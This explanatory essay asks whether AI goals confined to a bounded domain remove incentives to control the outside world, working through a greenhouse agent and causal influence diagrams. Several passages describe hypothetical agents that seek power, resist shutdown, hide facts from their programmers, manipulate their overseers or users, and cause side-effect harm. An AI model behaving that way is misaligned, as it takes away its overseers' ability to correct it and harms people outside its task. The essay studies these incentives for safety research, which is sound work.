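# Goals confined to a bounded domain and the incentive to control the outside world

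## What is a local goal, and what is it meant to prevent?

A local goal concerns only what happens inside one bounded part of the world. AI safety researchers are interested in local goals because they worry about agents with wider ones. An agent with a stake in the whole world has a reason to control much of it, including the people who might want to stop the agent. If the agent cared only about what happens inside one building, it might have no reason to control anything outside. Causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, give a way to work out whether this is true.

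Take an agent that runs a single greenhouse. It sets the heating, opens the water valves and feeds the soil, and its utility (the number it tries to make as high as possible) is the weight of the tomatoes there on day 30. The greenhouse during those thirty days is the agent's *domain*: the bounded part of the world, fixed in advance, that the goal is about. Temperature, water and soil belong to the domain, so they are *inside variables*, and so is the crop itself. The *outside variables* are quantities that don't belong to it:

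- the power grid
- the weather
- a data centre that rents out computing time
- the seed supplier's records
- the office where the agent's operator works

A local goal is a utility function that depends only on variables inside the bounded domain. A utility function based on tomato weight alone is local, but adding the operator's bank balance would make it non-local.

### Why a stake in the wider world is a reason to control it

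*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. In the usual model, each possible outcome has a utility, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A heating plan that is certain to yield 40 kilograms is therefore better than one with an equal chance of yielding 60 or 10, which averages 35.

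An agent's final goal is what it values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. The greenhouse agent wants a full water tank only because tomatoes need water. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 pointed out that some means serve almost any end, an idea now known as instrumental convergence. Survival is useful for nearly every final goal, because an agent that no longer exists can't tend tomatoes or do anything else. Money, energy and computing power are similarly useful. Keeping the final goal as it is also helps, since an agent that comes to prefer cucumbers will grow fewer tomatoes.

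None of this requires a separate drive for power. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* points out that people on an aeroplane bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, and we don't need to suppose that they enjoy buying tickets. The same entry gives an example of why a small goal may not be enough to prevent this behaviour. A superintelligent agent that wants one button to stay pressed for as long as possible would build fortresses around the button and store energy to keep them repaired. If its probability of success were already 0.999, the mass-energy of another star might raise that to 0.9999.

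The same reasoning puts the agent in conflict with its operators. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition not to resist when its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. Arbital argues that a capable agent would lack this disposition by default, and would try to avoid shutdown, oppose changes to its utility function, and keep its programmers from learning facts that might lead them to make such changes. The greenhouse agent would have reason to do this even without any hostility, because a shutdown on day 12 means a poor harvest on day 30.

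Tarsney tests the claim in a formal model, where an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events. A position in the tree gives more power when it offers a larger set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random, to represent complete ignorance of its goals. If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, the random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent takes it with probability 1. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict which option the random agent is more likely to choose in every case. He thinks the argument is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

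A local goal takes away some of the ignorance that these results assume. Write an outcome as a pair $(i, o)$, where $i$ lists the values of the inside variables and $o$ the values of the outside ones. A local utility function has the form $u(i, o) = v(i)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_i P(i)\, v(i).$$

An agent with a local goal judges plans only by the probabilities they give to values inside the domain. Suppose the greenhouse agent could gain power over the operator's office. If none of the plans this opened up would change the odds of any harvest, the agent would not give up even a gram of tomatoes for that power. If some of them would improve the odds, the power would be worth having, and the local goal would not stop the agent from seeking it. We therefore need to know when power outside the greenhouse can improve the harvest inside it.

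Arbital comes close to this point in a caveat, which suggests that an agent might take only the minimum resources for its task if it had low impact built in and if bounded effort inside a bounded region of space and time could satisfy its goals. The greenhouse agent's goal is confined to a bounded region, but the agent doesn't meet the other conditions, because no weight of tomatoes is enough for it and nothing in its utility function penalises what it does elsewhere.

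### Causal graphs

A causal graph consists of nodes and arrows. Each node is a variable, something that can take different values, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and three equations describe the rest:

- gas level = gas connected × knob
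- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on the grill

For each equation, the graph has an arrow from every variable on the right-hand side to the variable on the left. Starting at the knob, the arrows run knob → gas level → flame → meat cooked. A chain whose arrows all point the same way is a *directed path*. The knob is an *ancestor* of every later variable on the path, and those variables are its *descendants*. An ancestor one arrow away is a *parent*.

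An *intervention* sets a variable by overriding whatever normally determines it. For example, someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, so that the flame no longer depends on the gas. In the equations, a constant replaces the formula for the flame, and all the other formulas stay the same. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrows that point into the variable (Wang, Richardson and Robins, *Causal Inference*, 2025). If the gas is connected, the igniter pressed, the meat on and the knob at 3, the meat comes out well done. If an intervention then holds the flame at 1, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. Changes travel only forward along arrows, so if no directed path leads from one variable to another, no intervention on the first can alter the second.

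An arrow in these graphs shows that there is an effect, but not how large it is. Anyone who leaves out an arrow is claiming that there is no direct effect, and may be wrong.

Here is part of the graph for the greenhouse:

- weather → temperature → tomatoes
- power grid → temperature → tomatoes (through the heaters)
- power grid → water → tomatoes (through the pumps)
- operator's office → agent's settings → water → tomatoes

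Good seed leads both to good entries in the seed supplier's records and to heavy tomatoes, so the graph contains records ← seed quality → tomatoes. Both arrows point away from seed quality. The records therefore carry information about the harvest, but forging them would not increase the harvest unless somebody acted on the forged entries.

The tomato goal is local because it is defined only in terms of the tomatoes, which are inside the domain. But the weather, the grid and the office can all affect the tomatoes, directly or indirectly. Whether something is worth controlling depends on whether it can affect the tomatoes, even if the goal isn't about it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a formal test on graphs for what it calls an instrumental control incentive.

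### Locality as distance

Adam Shimi's *Locality of Goals* (2020), an earlier attempt to make the idea of a local goal precise, proposed measuring locality by how far from a system one must look to check whether it has achieved its goal. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as a goal can be. Keeping a room at 23 °C is less local, and ending all deaths from cancer is much less local.

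Shimi started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remarks on thermostats. A thermostat's mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. Although it is natural to describe a thermostat as wanting the room warm, Shimi reads its goal as concerning the state of its sensor. With a camera, a position signal and some general reasoning added, the device would suit fewer and fewer other settings, so the description "wants this room warm" would begin to fit.

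He combined this with a classification that he credits to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Draw a line around a system, and its goal can depend on four things:

| The goal depends on | Shimi's example |
|---|---|
| Input | A thermostat's sensor reading |
| Output | A robot that just twitches |
| Internals | A depressed person who wants only to feel good |
| Environment | Most human goals |

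Many goals concern both a system's input and its environment. The distinction matters for safety because the typical failures differ. A system with a goal about its input may tamper with its own sensor (wireheading). A system with a goal about distant parts of the environment may seek resources and wreck things the goal leaves out.

Shimi's definition takes a model of the world, possibly a causal graph, and finds the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains enough to evaluate the goal. Locality is inversely proportional to its radius:

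$$\text{locality} \propto \frac{1}{r_{\min}}.$$

If the model includes time, the ball also extends into the past and the future. A robot that wants to twitch as much as possible for the next second then has a more local goal than one that wants to do so forever. Shimi called this a first exploration, far from a formalization, and the comments under his post show why.

One commenter objected that the distance depends on how the world turns out and has no bound in the worst case. Somebody could move the room to the other side of the continent, or cut it into four pieces and send each to a different galaxy. If such cases are allowed, nearly every goal about the environment gets a locality of zero, while goals about inputs, outputs and internals cluster around one, so the number adds little to the classification. Fixing the domain in advance answers part of this objection. If the goal is about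 the crop at this site on day 30, moving the greenhouse does not enlarge the region that counts.

The same commenter noted that the radius doesn't distinguish how much an agent cares about from how far away it is. An agent that cares about an entire galaxy gets the same score as one that cares only about a single vase on the galaxy's far side. The greenhouse example has a milder version of this problem. If the agent's program runs on a server 300 kilometres away, its goal counts as far less local than if the server is in the greenhouse, though the domain is the same. The commenter suggested measuring the size of the region instead, for instance by adding up the radii of several small balls that together cover everything relevant. Shimi made a similar point in reply to another reader. In distributed computing, where his intuition came from, researchers measure how far through a network one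 must look to solve a problem, and some also measure how large a part of the network one must look at, whatever its shape.

Size is a better measure of a goal's locality than distance, but neither is the right measure for the question of control, because both describe the region one must inspect to *check* the goal. An agent looking for ways to raise its utility needs to know what *affects* the goal. One can weigh the tomatoes without leaving the greenhouse, but a power station 200 kilometres away can ruin them overnight, while a shed five metres away may have no effect on them. Directed paths capture this difference because they trace which things affect the tomatoes. A radius can't, since any circle around the greenhouse that is large enough to include the power station also includes the shed.

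The commenter had a more radical doubt as well: a system can only ever check its inputs, outputs and internal state, so perhaps no goal is really about the environment. There is some mathematics on the side of this doubt. Let $O$ be everything the agent observes, $A$ its actions, and $u$ a utility that also depends on facts it never sees. Define

$$u'(O, A) = \mathbb{E}[u \mid O, A],$$

the utility the agent should expect given what it saw and did. An agent that maximises the expected value of $u'$ behaves exactly like one that maximises the expected value of $u$. Behaviour alone therefore can't reveal whether a goal concerns tomatoes or observations and actions. For the present purpose this is less damaging than it looks. The rewriting changes the arguments of the utility function and leaves the world as it was, so if seizing a generator was the best plan under $u$, it is still the best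 plan under $u'$. It does mean that one has to specify the goal and the domain first and then trace what affects them, because relabelling a goal as local achieves nothing.

### The hope

Shimi's ball extends through time as well as space, which suggests a parallel with short horizons. An agent that cares only about outcomes up to a fixed time is supposed to have no reason to fight over what comes later. The hope is that a boundary in space would likewise leave an agent no reason to fight over the outside world. The greenhouse agent would have no stake in the grid, the data centre or the office, so it would work on heating and watering and leave the rest alone, however capable it became. Separation of this kind works in at least one extreme case. The post *lower stakes alignment scenario* imagines an AI at work in one half of a universe, with no humans in that half for it to kill, and concludes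 that the danger from power-seeking depends partly on the structure of the environment. There, the environment keeps the AI and the humans apart, whereas a local goal would have to produce the same restraint in an agent whose greenhouse draws power from the public grid and is exposed to the weather.

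## How does a causal diagram show what an agent has reason to control?

The greenhouse graph shows what affects the tomatoes. An *influence diagram* also marks which variable the agent chooses and which one it tries to raise. Decision analysts developed these diagrams to help people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict what a system trained to pursue a given objective will do.

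### Putting the agent into the graph

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph without loops, with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent its utility, and structure nodes represent everything else. No arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

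Suppose the greenhouse agent has a single decision, which is whether to call the power company and ask it to repair a worn line. The diagram is then:

- call → power grid → tomatoes
- weather → tomatoes

The call is the decision node and the weight of the tomatoes is the utility node. To work out what the agent should do we also need numbers, and a *structural causal influence model* supplies them. It consists of the diagram and three further parts:

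- for each node, a background variable that stands for everything the diagram leaves out
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another
- for each node except the decision, a function that computes its value from its parents and its background variable

For the grid, let the background variable be a ticket drawn at random, numbered from 1 to 100. The power stays steady on tickets 1 to 90 if the agent doesn't call, and on tickets 1 to 99 if it does. In average weather, the greenhouse yields 100 kg with steady power and 60 kg without it.

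The decision has no function until the agent adopts one. That function is the agent's *policy*, written $\pi$: a rule that gives a decision for everything the agent might observe, possibly with some randomness. This agent observes nothing before it decides, so it can only call, not call, or pick between the two at random. Once a policy fills the gap, the model is an ordinary set of equations like those for the gas grill, and we can calculate the expected yield:

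$$\text{no call: } 0.90 \times 100 + 0.10 \times 60 = 96 \text{ kg}$$

$$\text{call: } 0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 60 = 99.6 \text{ kg}$$

An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected utility, so the optimal policy here is to call. The gain of 3.6 kg comes entirely from tickets 91 to 99, where the call saves 40 kg of tomatoes.

### Value of control

One way to ask whether an agent has a reason to control a variable $X$ is to imagine that it could set $X$ however it liked, and see whether it would gain. The variable has positive *value of control* if

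$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}].$$

The left side is the best expected utility the agent can get without changing how $X$ is determined. The right side is the best it can get if it may also replace the function that determines $X$ with any other function $g^X$ of the same inputs. For the grid, the left side is 99.6 kg and the right side is 100 kg, because the agent would make the power steady on every ticket. Control of the grid is therefore worth 0.4 kg. If a sunny month adds 5 kg to the average harvest, control of the weather is worth 5 kg.

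But the agent cannot control the weather. In 2019, Everitt and others proposed an "intervention incentive", which an agent has on any variable with positive value of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that this exaggerates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. Under the 2019 definition, a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring that about. They instead proposed a "control incentive", which counts only the influence an agent can exert through its own decision. *Agent Incentives* renamed it the *instrumental control incentive* a year later and kept value of control as a separate concept.

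### Instrumental control incentives

A decision can affect utility by several routes, so the definition has to isolate the effect that passes through $X$. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online, which could affect test results both directly and by changing how many students attend. We can isolate the second effect by supposing that the lecture is not online but attendance is what it would have been if it were. The test result in this case is a *nested potential response*.

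For a decision $D$, a variable $X$ and a utility $U$, the nested potential response is $U_{X_d}$, which is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $d$ is some alternative decision.
- $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would have if the agent chose $d$.
- $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ had that value but everything else followed from the agent's actual decision.

The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is an alternative $d$ such that

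$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D].$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_D$ stands for the values of the parents of $D$, which the agent observes before deciding. The subscript $\pi^*$ means that the agent follows that policy.

In the greenhouse, the optimal policy is to call, so the right side is 99.6 kg. Let $d$ be "don't call". The grid would then be steady on only 90 tickets, so the left side is 96 kg. The two sides differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the power grid, an outside variable, although its goal is local. The weather is the same whether or not the agent calls, so both sides are 99.6 kg and the agent has no such incentive.

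The nested response does more work when the call has a second effect. Suppose that time spent on the telephone keeps the agent from its other tasks and costs 1 kg of tomatoes:

| | Cost of the call: 1 kg | Cost of the call: 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yield if the agent calls | 98.6 kg | 94.6 kg |
| Expected yield if it doesn't | 96 kg | 96 kg |
| Optimal decision | Call | Don't call |
| Yield if only the grid were as under the other decision | 95 kg | 99.6 kg |

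In the first column, calling raises the harvest by 2.6 kg overall, but its effect through the grid alone is 3.6 kg (98.6 minus 95). The second column shows that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive without acting on it. The agent leaves the grid alone because calling would lower the harvest overall, but it still has the incentive because the call's effect through the grid alone would raise the harvest from 96 to 99.6 kg.

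The incentive can also give the agent a reason to be careful. If running every heater at once could cut off the power supply, the agent has an incentive to control the grid, and would act on that incentive by running fewer heaters.

The weather has value of control but no instrumental control incentive. The grid would be the reverse case if a call made steady power certain. The agent could then already get 100 kg, so further control of the grid would have no value to it. It would still have an instrumental control incentive on the grid, because the harvest would fall to 96 kg if the grid behaved as it does without the call. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a summary of this research by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, compares the state of the world before an agent's action with the state after it. The agent would value control over both states, but it has an instrumental control incentive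 only on the later state and the reward that comes with it.

### The path test

Calculating nested responses takes numbers that we often don't have. Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows alone settle part of the question. A diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if at least one model with that diagram contains the incentive, and this is so if and only if there is a directed path

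$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U.$$

One half of the theorem is *soundness*, meaning that if there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever numbers the model uses. This holds because if no path runs from $D$ through $X$ to $U$, then either no path runs from $D$ to $X$, or none runs from $X$ to $U$. In the first case, changing the decision can't change $X$, so $X_d = X$. In the second, changing $X$ can't change $U$. Either way, $U_{X_d} = U$ for every draw of the background variables, so the expected values are equal.

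The other half is *completeness*, which means that if there is a path, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. To prove this, let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable along the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If $X$ took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the utility would fall from 1 to 0. So no test based only on the arrows can rule out more cases than this one.

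Finding a path is therefore weaker evidence than finding none. Suppose a call to the power company raises the voltage from 230 to 235, while the pumps fail only below 200. The call affects the voltage and the voltage can affect the tomatoes, but the agent has no incentive to call if the voltage never comes near 200. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. Arrows also don't show the size of an effect, so the path through the grid would look the same if the call added only a thousandth of a gram of tomatoes.

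The test for value of control first removes any arrow from a useless observation to the decision, then needs only a path from $X$ to $U$. Without the first step, a variable could pass just because the agent observes it before deciding. An optimal policy can ignore a useless observation, such as last night's football results in the case of the greenhouse agent.

Here are the results for four outside variables, assuming that the agent doesn't read the seed supplier's records and that the company's repair crew closes a road to do the work:

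| Variable | Path from the call? | Path to the tomatoes? | Value of control? | Instrumental control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weather | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traffic on the road | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seed supplier's records | No | No | No | No |

The operator's office, which can affect the tomatoes through the agent's settings, would be a fifth case. If the agent can only call the power company, there is no path from its decision to the office. Letting it also send the operator messages adds a path, and the diagram then admits an incentive to influence the operator's decisions. Everitt and colleagues describe the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry about AI systems that manipulate their overseers as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

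The paper's main example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks, not from the user's opinions. The posts influence those opinions, which influence later clicks, so there is a path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. The system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system can't change them after the fact, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

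### Sets of variables, side effects and intentions

Carey's thesis includes *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a longer, revised version of the 2021 paper. Its definition now covers sets of variables. This helps when, for example, two power lines serve the greenhouse and either is enough. Both lines keep working if there is a call and fail otherwise. If only one line were as it would have been without the call, the other would still supply the power, so the agent has no incentive to control either line alone. But if both were as they would have been without the call, the harvest would drop to 60 kg, so the agent does have an incentive to control the pair. Calculating the incentive for one outside variable at a time could miss this, although the path test would flag both lines.

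The revised paper also deals with side effects. The closed road has no effect on the tomatoes, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the traffic. But every optimal policy includes the call, which disrupts the traffic anyway. Carey calls this an *impact incentive*. Given a baseline policy, such as never calling, and a measure of distance, there is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it further than some threshold from its value under the baseline. A diagram admits one whenever the variable and the utility are both descendants of the decision, even if no path connects the variable to the utility. An agent may therefore disturb something it has no reason to control.

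A third concept in the revised paper is intent, where Carey builds on earlier definitions by other researchers. On one definition, an agent that calls the power company intends to influence the grid if not calling would have been at least as good, provided that the grid were guaranteed to behave as it does after a call. In the greenhouse, not calling would then also yield 99.6 kg, so the agent did intend to influence the grid. Intent has the same path test as the instrumental control incentive, but applied to the world as the agent believes it to be. If the company ignores all calls and the agent doesn't know this, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the grid, but it may still call intending to influence it.

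### More than one decision

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out that one can treat the choice of a whole policy for a long task as a single decision. Doing so doesn't show what the agent has reason to control at each step, which may depend on what it does at the other steps.

Carey uses a combination lock as an example. The correct combination is 9, 9, and the agent chooses one digit and then the other. If the first digit is 9, the second matters, because only another 9 opens the lock. If the first digit is 8, nothing the agent does next can open it, so there is no incentive on the second digit. An incentive at one decision might thus be present:

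- whatever policy the agent follows
- under every optimal policy
- under at least one optimal policy
- under at least one policy of any kind

Each condition implies the ones below it. The second digit meets all but the first. Carey proves that the path test can still rule out all four kinds of incentive. If we treat every other decision as a chance event and find no path from the decision in question through $X$ to the utility, none of the four is possible.

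*MONA* (2025), which proposes a way to train agents that take many actions in a row, uses the lemma from *Agent Incentives* in a similar step-by-step analysis. For each action, the paper draws a diagram with that action as the only decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, paths run from an action through all later states and rewards, so the agent has a control incentive on each of them. Under the proposed method, the paths run only through the state that the action produces and the rewards attached to that state.

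When one decision depends on another, it helps to know which decisions have to be analysed together. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses a definition by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, under which one decision *strategically relies* on another if changing only the rule for the second can make an optimal rule for the first suboptimal. The second digit of the lock relies on the first in this sense, because entering 3 is as good as any other digit after an 8 but is a mistake after a 9. A graphical test can also show that one decision doesn't rely on another before anyone fills in the numbers.

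### When the diagram is wrong

All of these results assume that the diagram is correct. Designers are often in a good position to draw it, because they choose the agent's objective and much of what the agent is connected to. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, mentions a result that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, so data alone may not be enough. For example, someone who had only a table of the seed supplier's records and the harvests might draw an arrow from the records to the harvests and wrongly conclude that the agent could gain by forging records.

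*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) describes an automatic way to add utility nodes to the diagram. It starts with a causal graph and a breakdown of the agent's utility into pieces, each contributed by one variable together with its direct effects. Only variables with a nonzero contribution get a utility node, one each, but the others can still matter as means. For the tomato goal, the grid would have no utility node but would still lie on the path to one. The procedure makes the utility part of the diagram less arbitrary, but it can't supply a causal arrow that was missing from the original graph. If someone forgot that the heaters run on grid power, the path test would wrongly indicate that the agent has no reason to control the grid.

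A harder problem is that two diagrams of the same system can imply different incentives. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the system as an agent that maximises reward, the path from its action to the reward runs through the next state of the world, so the diagram admits an incentive on that state. But we could treat only the last step, picking the action, as the agent and the estimate itself as its utility. The next state is then not on any path to the utility, so the effect on it counts as a side effect. The system is physically the same in both cases, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to getting reward. A useful analysis has to include whatever process made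 the actions good at earning reward.

The analysis also assumes that the agent is optimal. A less capable agent might never find out that calling the power company helps, and a badly trained one might make calls that do nothing for the tomatoes. Fixed diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, for example if the greenhouse switches to its own generator halfway through the month.

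Carey warns that when another player observes the agent's policy and reacts strategically, influence can travel by routes that the original graph doesn't show. For example, the operator might read the greenhouse agent's policy before day 1 and use it to decide how much water to allow the agent. The policy would then affect the harvest through the operator's office, even if nothing the agent does during the thirty days affects that office.

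## If nothing outside can affect the goal, is the reason to control the outside gone?

The answer is yes, as far as instrumental control incentives go. But this condition is much stronger than having a local goal, and a third condition lies close to both:

- *Local goal*: every argument of the utility function is an inside variable.
- *Causal closure*: no outside variable is an ancestor of the utility.
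- *No outside route*: no directed path runs from the agent's decision through an outside variable to the utility.

In a causal diagram, the arguments of a utility function are the parents of the utility node. A local goal requires only that these parents lie inside the domain, so outside events can still affect utility through them. Causal closure rules out those indirect paths as well.

### What follows from what

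Causal closure implies that there is no outside route. Suppose there were a route

$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U$$

where $X$ is an outside variable. The part from $X$ onwards is itself a directed path, so $X$ would be an ancestor of $U$, and closure rules that out. The path test then says that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any outside variable, whatever the numbers in the model.

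The same holds for groups of outside variables, such as the pair of power lines. If there is no outside route, then for each variable in the group, either the decision can't affect it or it can't affect the utility, so the agent can't gain through the group.

Closure also removes the value of controlling the outside. An agent may value control over something it can't reach, as the greenhouse agent does with the weather. But if the greenhouse were causally closed, the agent would gain nothing from being able to control the weather.

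This difference matters when an agent gains new abilities. Suppose the greenhouse agent cannot reach the power company until somebody installs a telephone. The telephone adds an arrow from the agent's decision to the grid, and since the grid already affects the tomatoes, the agent can now affect them through the grid. In a closed greenhouse, the telephone would add the same arrow, but the grid still couldn't affect the tomatoes. Only an action that made a new connection into the greenhouse could undo the closure. If the agent can order a cable and plug the heaters into the grid, there is a path from the grid to the tomatoes even before the agent buys the cable. So the diagram has to include connections the agent could make as well as those that already exist.

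A local goal implies neither of the other conditions, as some variations on the greenhouse show:

| Utility and situation | Local goal? | Causal closure? | No outside route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes; the agent can call the power company | Yes | No | No |
| Tomatoes; the grid matters, but the agent can't affect anything outside | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tomatoes plus a bonus for sunny days; the agent can't affect anything outside | No | No | Yes |
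| Tomatoes; nothing outside affects them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Designers may have good reasons to leave a variable out of an agent's objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give several. It may be unethical to rank users' political views, or illegal to reward an agent for moving the market price of an asset. Designers may also want to divide up roles, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. But leaving a variable out doesn't remove the incentive to control it. The paper divides the state of the world into a robust part $S$ and a "delicate" part $Z$, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully. Each part can affect the other at the next time step. Even if the reward $R$ depends only on $S$, there is still a path

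$$A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$$

from the agent's action $A_0$ through the delicate state. The recommender system in *Agent Incentives* fits this pattern, with its users' opinions as $Z$ and their clicks as part of $S$. If we count $Z$ as outside and $S$ as inside, the system has a local goal without causal closure.

Arrows into the agent's decision can also form part of a path from the outside to the goal. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who reads the weather forecast before he decides whether to water his lawn. The forecast can affect the grass through his decision, and he might value control over it, in that he would like it to be more accurate. Under strict closure, then, the greenhouse agent can't use any news from outside while it works. If it makes several decisions, an early one might change the outside information it reads before a later one, which would create a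 route to the goal through the outside.

### Rewriting the goal

One can also often choose the arguments of a utility function freely, which is another reason not to rely on them. John Wentworth showed this in a comment under his post *The Pointers Problem*. The post models a human as an agent whose utility depends on latent variables, which are parts of its world model that it doesn't observe directly. Averaging over these variables gives a utility $u'(O, A)$ that depends on observations and actions and leads to the same behaviour.

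Suppose an agent in the greenhouse cares only about the number of fish in a pond ten kilometres away, which it can watch on a screen. Its utility $u$ depends on an outside variable. Let $u'$ be the expected number of fish, given the picture on the screen and the agent's own actions. The screen and the actions are inside the greenhouse, so $u'$ is local, yet an agent maximising $u'$ will treat the pond exactly as it would if it were maximising $u$. It wouldn't gain by tampering with the screen, because the tampering is one of the actions used to calculate $u'$.

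A goal about almost anything can pass the test for locality in this way. Tracing causes is more informative. The pond affects the picture, and the picture affects $u'$. The pond is therefore a causal ancestor of the utility under either description, so closure fails.

But it is safer to trace the causes back from whatever the formula for $u'$ stands for, whether fish or tomatoes, than from $u'$ itself. If we take away the screen, $u'$ depends only on the agent's actions. A diagram with $u'$ as the utility then has no path through the pond, although the agent still does whatever is best for the fish. The effect on the pond is built into the formula for $u'$, which somebody had to work out from a model in which the actions affect the fish. Christiano's Q-learning example has the same structure, with an estimate of reward in place of the reward.

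*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* gives a more general reason to look at causes. Its main idea is that probability flows from causes to effects, while value flows from effects to causes. For example, having a headache affects whether a pill is worth taking because one believes the pill relieves headaches. Someone who learned that the pill has no effect should stop considering the headache when deciding whether to take it. Similarly, the power grid matters to the greenhouse agent only because it affects the tomatoes.

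### Closing the greenhouse

We can close the greenhouse one step at a time. Suppose the agent can phone the power company, the waterworks, the operator's office, and a neighbour whose bonfires send smoke in through the vents. All four can affect the tomatoes, and a call can influence each. The agent can't influence the weather, but it would value control over it.

Almost everything in the greenhouse has causes outside it. For example, a glazier fitted the panes and a supplier bred the seed. But these events were over before day 1, so the agent can't change them. We can therefore take the state of the greenhouse on the morning of day 1 as given, and count only outside variables from then on.

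The operator first installs a battery that can run all the equipment for thirty days. This removes both of the grid's original arrows, through the heaters and through the pumps. Yet the agent still has a reason to call the power company, because the waterworks run on grid power:

power grid → mains water → water in the greenhouse → tomatoes

The call was worth 3.6 kg of tomatoes when a power failure meant losing 40 kg. If a failure now means losing only 10 kg, the call is worth 0.9 kg. The battery has reduced the incentive but not removed it.

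Next, the operator seals the vents to keep out the smoke. Sunlight and cold would still get through the glass, so the operator replaces it with insulated walls and electric lamps. A tank with thirty days' supply of water then makes the mains irrelevant, and therefore the grid too, so the agent has nothing to gain from the call to the power company. The office can still change the agent's settings, so the operator finally locks them until day 30.

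| After this step | Outside variables the agent has an incentive to control | Outside variables it would value control over but can't influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grid, waterworks, bonfires, office | Weather |
| Battery | Grid, waterworks, bonfires, office | Weather |
| Sealed air, insulated walls and lamps | Grid, waterworks, office | None |
| Stored water | Office | None |
| Locked settings | None | None |

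The first step shows that removing some arrows may not remove the incentive to control the grid. The grid had three paths to the tomatoes, and the incentive lasted until all three were gone.

Changes like these can also create connections that are missing from the graph. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* assumes that a graph includes every shared effect of any two of its variables, an assumption it calls *value sufficiency*. Drinking orange juice may seem unrelated to taking a medicine until one learns that together they produce a nasty side effect. In the greenhouse, the new water tank and the lorries on the road outside might each be harmless alone, but the tank's weight and the lorries' vibration could together crack the foundations. Anyone who left out this shared effect would wrongly conclude that the traffic can't affect the tomatoes.

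### Influence in the other direction

A closed domain can still produce something useful, because causal closure rules out arrows into the domain but allows arrows out of it. On day 30 the operator can open the door, sell 100 kg of tomatoes, and take out a record of the temperatures and watering times, which other growers could copy. The harvest affects the market and the record affects other greenhouses, but neither effect can change what the tomatoes weighed on day 30.

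Results could even come out during the thirty days. A one-way cable might send temperature readings to the office, as long as nobody there could do anything to the greenhouse in response. If a low reading brought someone running with a spare heater, there would be a path

temperature → office → spare heater → tomatoes

and the greenhouse would no longer be closed.

The agent's goal doesn't depend on whether people outside find its results useful. They can learn from the temperature record because the agent had to choose good temperatures to grow a heavy crop, and a separate device logged them. A report written by the agent would be less reliable because, once the greenhouse is closed, the agent gains nothing by either getting the facts right or misleading its readers.

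### Harm without a motive

The agent can also do harm through its effects outside the domain. Suppose fertiliser drains from the greenhouse into a stream, and an extra kilogram of it would add one gram to the harvest and kill all the fish. The agent has no instrumental control incentive on the stream, but it will still use the fertiliser because it values the extra gram of tomatoes and doesn't value the fish. In Carey's terms, it can have an impact incentive on the stream without a control incentive.

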